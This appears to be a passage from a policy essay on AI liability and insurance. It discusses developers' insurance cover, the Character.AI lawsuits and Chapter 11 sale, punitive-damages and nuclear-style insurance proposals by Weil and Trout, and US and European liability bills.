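The leading developers have little insurance compared with the harm they might cause. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also accepted uncapped liability for some third-party claims in agreements with outside model evaluators. It warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe AI incident.

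A rich developer without insurance must pay for ordinary accidents itself, so it keeps its incentive to prevent them, but a small deployer without insurance leaves its victims unpaid.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policies to develop an American AI insurance market. Allen aims to speed up AI adoption, but a working market could also help victims. Whether it made AI safer would depend on how well insurers could tell careful firms from careless ones.

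### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

The lawsuits against Character.AI are an example of people suing a developer with little money, though the harm was far from catastrophic. Former Google engineers founded the company in 2021 to offer chatbots that play characters, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Google later struck a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company and rehired its founders, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*.

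In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after talking to one of Character.AI's chatbots. Other families also sued, and the plaintiffs argued that Google had substantially participated in developing the technology. A federal judge held that such an app can count as a product, which allowed product liability claims to go ahead.

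In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle that case and four related ones, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). Other lawsuits continued.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026. It blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its chief executive cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

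The lawsuits probably made things worse, but the company would have been losing a lot of money even without them. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it had reduced its computing costs but was still losing $8–9 million a month. A company losing that much needs new investors, and the lawsuits may have discouraged them.

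Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and planned an auction. Disney, which wanted a non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property, made the baseline bid of $20 million. According to the company's December 2026 notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The winning bid was about 3% of the company's value in 2023. If the debts were exactly $50 million and creditors received $32 million, they would recover 64 cents on the dollar. Bankruptcy costs, any secured loans and additional injury claims would reduce that recovery.

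Families who received their settlement money before Character.AI's bankruptcy are in the best position. Anyone the company still owes money is ordinarily an unsecured creditor. The automatic stay halts the remaining lawsuits against the company, which did not explain in its first bankruptcy filings how it would treat them. Liability insurance, if the company has any, could provide some money beyond the sale price.

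Google is the more promising source of compensation, because the stay does not normally protect it and it can easily pay. But new claimants would have to prove that Google was responsible for a chatbot that another company ran. The buyer will probably take the platform free of most old claims. According to Bot Mutiny, state attorneys general have asked that any sale address child safety and privacy. Those terms may do more to protect future users than to compensate past ones.

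There is no good evidence that Character.AI arranged its structure to avoid these claims. It looks more like a small company that ran out of money than like Kerr-McGee. However, its founders had returned to Google before the first family sued, so they probably lost much less in the bankruptcy than one would expect from the fall in the company's value.

### Which earlier evidence applies to AI

The *Bestfoods* study is the most relevant, and it found that plants did less to prevent pollution once their parent companies gained protection from liability. AI developers might respond similarly if they could leave dangerous work in a poorly funded subsidiary. But Superfund clean-ups are fairly common and typically cost tens of millions of dollars. Nobody has measured how companies respond to a small chance of a trillion-dollar loss, and managers might ignore that risk even if their company could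 pay.

The Texas bond rule, which drove out many small drillers with poor records, is a good guide to how a similar rule would affect small AI deployers. But Texas officials knew roughly what it costs to plug a well, and nobody has a comparable figure for an AI disaster.

Asbestos is a better guide to slower harms, such as psychological harm to large numbers of chatbot users, than to a sudden disaster. Owners of asbestos companies had decades to withdraw their profits before claims arrived, whereas an attack on a power grid would produce claims almost immediately. A rich developer facing thousands of claims for slower harms might try a spin-off or a Texas two-step.

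Evidence from oil shipping suggests that companies do work themselves when they might have to pay for a contractor's accidents. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off dangerous customers, but it loses most of that control if it lets people download the model. Many of the people who use a downloaded model will also have few assets to pay damages. Developers have commercial reasons for choosing between these approaches too, so their choices would be weak evidence of liability's effect.

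### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed charging developers for disasters before they happen. In an essay for Noema, he considers an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any insurance it could plausibly have, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent further deaths.

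Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts could instead use punitive damages to collect part of this cost before a disaster happens. If a model causes an accident that its developer can pay for, and the accident shows that the developer also risked a disaster it could not pay for, the developer would pay for both the accident and that risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also recommends strict liability, because current law usually requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

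Consider the $500 billion developer again. A 1% chance of $5 trillion in harm includes $4.5 trillion that victims could never collect, so the expected uncollectable harm is $45 billion a year. Suppose the same flaw has a 20% chance of causing a small accident instead, with $100 million of harm. A court could set the punitive damages at

expected uncollectable harm ÷ chance of the small accident

which is $45 billion ÷ 0.20, or $225 billion. The developer then expects to pay the missing $45 billion a year, even if the disaster never happens.

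| Chance of a small accident | Punitive damages needed | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $90 billion | Yes |
| 20% | $225 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $450 billion | Yes |
| 5% | $900 billion | No |

The proposal therefore works only if small accidents are common enough. If the chance of a small accident is below about 9%, the punitive damages exceed what this developer is worth, and the judgment-proof problem returns. The proposal also fails if the first serious accident is the disaster itself.

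Commenters on Weil's post objected that developers might prevent the small accidents without making a disaster less likely. In the example, if the punitive damages stayed at $225 billion, a filter that halves the chance of a small accident would save the developer $22.5 billion a year but prevent only $10 million of expected harm. Halving the chance of disaster would save the developer $2.5 billion, although it would prevent $25 billion of expected harm.

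Weil accepts this problem. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the uncollectable risk rise and fall together. If the court knew that the filter had left the risk of disaster unchanged, it would double the damages to $450 billion, and the filter would save the developer almost nothing. If it knew that the developer had halved the risk of disaster, it would halve the damages to $112.5 billion. The developer would then save $25 billion a year in total, which is exactly what the measure is worth to society.

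This answer works in theory, but a court would have to estimate both probabilities, and experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe. A judge or jury could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the true risk were 0.1% rather than 1%, the right award would be $22.5 billion instead of $225 billion.

Constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and punitive damages of $225 billion would be 2,250 times compensation of $100 million. In 1993, however, the Court upheld punitive damages of more than 500 times the actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more harm. Weil's approach might survive on similar reasoning, but it would go far beyond any earlier case.

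Another critic, the law professor John McGinnis, opposes strict liability for AI itself. He argues that courts see the harm a system causes but not all of its benefits, so strict liability could discourage systems that help people overall (quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Under strict liability, however, a court does not have to weigh those benefits, because the developer compares its own income with the harm. His objection is strongest when many benefits go to people who never pay the developer, as when other companies copy a medical discovery.

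The proposal also does nothing about small developers, which could not pay large punitive damages. By February 2026 Weil had added an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages, which would complicate this requirement.

### Insurance based on nuclear power

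In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout models AI liability on the nuclear industry's. Trout proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done so. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to work out whether to sue the developer, a deployer or a cloud provider. The law would cap this liability and require developers to insure against it.

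Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Because they would pay for an accident, they would have reason to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on safety and lobby for stricter rules. Compulsory insurance would also address a version of the winner's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. An insurer with a more realistic estimate would charge that developer a high premium. Trout does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation.

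The cap leaves the largest harms uncovered, as it does under the Price-Anderson Act. In another 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government insure those harms and charge every developer a fee based on its risk. In the running example, the fee for the uncollectable part would be $45 billion a year. Halving the risk would cut the fee by $22.5 billion and the developer's expected damages by $2.5 billion, so the developer would gain $25 billion, the same amount as society.

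Developers would pay this fee before any disaster, so unlike damages it could deter a disaster that nobody survives. The risk is again hard to estimate. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own staff, using a scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. This gives people a reason to answer honestly even if nobody can check whether they are right.

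Experts who answer honestly can still misjudge the risk. If they put it at 1%, the fee would be $45 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. If they put it at 0.01%, the fee would be $450 million, which a leading developer could afford. The choice of experts could therefore decide whether developers stay in business, and developers would lobby hard over it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to advanced AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". A reactor accident is easier to define because radiation comes from a known site and engineers can measure it.

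The nuclear industry's pool of payments would also be hard to copy, because there are few leading AI developers. If five of them each agreed to pay $20 billion after an accident, the pool would provide $100 billion, or 2% of a $5 trillion loss. The pool might be more useful for encouraging developers to inspect one another, since each would have to pay for a rival's accident. But inspections would require them to share sensitive information with competitors.

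### Bills that would change AI liability

American lawmakers have mostly approached advanced AI through disclosure rules. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as catastrophic, but caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires developers to carry insurance.

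Several bills would make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A Rhode Island bill from the same year proposed strict liability for some injuries to people who had not used the model. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, but the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

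Other bills would limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers disclose how the models work. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, would have protected developers from liability even for disasters causing at least $1 billion in damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

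Such protection is hard to justify for harms that developers can afford to compensate. A $1 billion claim is less than 1% of the cash Anthropic held before its share sale, so liability could still deter harms of that size. Publishing a safety report costs much less than following a good one. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what nuclear companies pay, but in return it guarantees victims billions of dollars, whereas the Illinois bill offered victims nothing comparable.

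### Should liability or regulation come first?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people.

Weil has the better argument for harms that developers can pay for, which are probably most of the harms that will reach a court. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was a little over 1% of its cash. A developer also usually knows its models' weaknesses better than an official does, and liability gives it a reason to act on that knowledge. Victims' main obstacle is proving their case. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, a court must decide whether the model made a difference and whether the developer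 should have prevented the misuse.

The case for regulation is stronger than the case for liability when harm could reach trillions of dollars or when deployers have almost no assets, because regulation does not rely on anyone paying for the harm afterwards. An official can require tests before a model's release and fine firms that skip them, but would still need developers' help to learn which tests matter.

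To deter AI developers, penalties would have to be much larger than they are now. A developer that would lose $10 billion in sales by delaying a model has little financial reason to fear a $1 million fine, so regulators would need either fines in the billions or the power to block the release.
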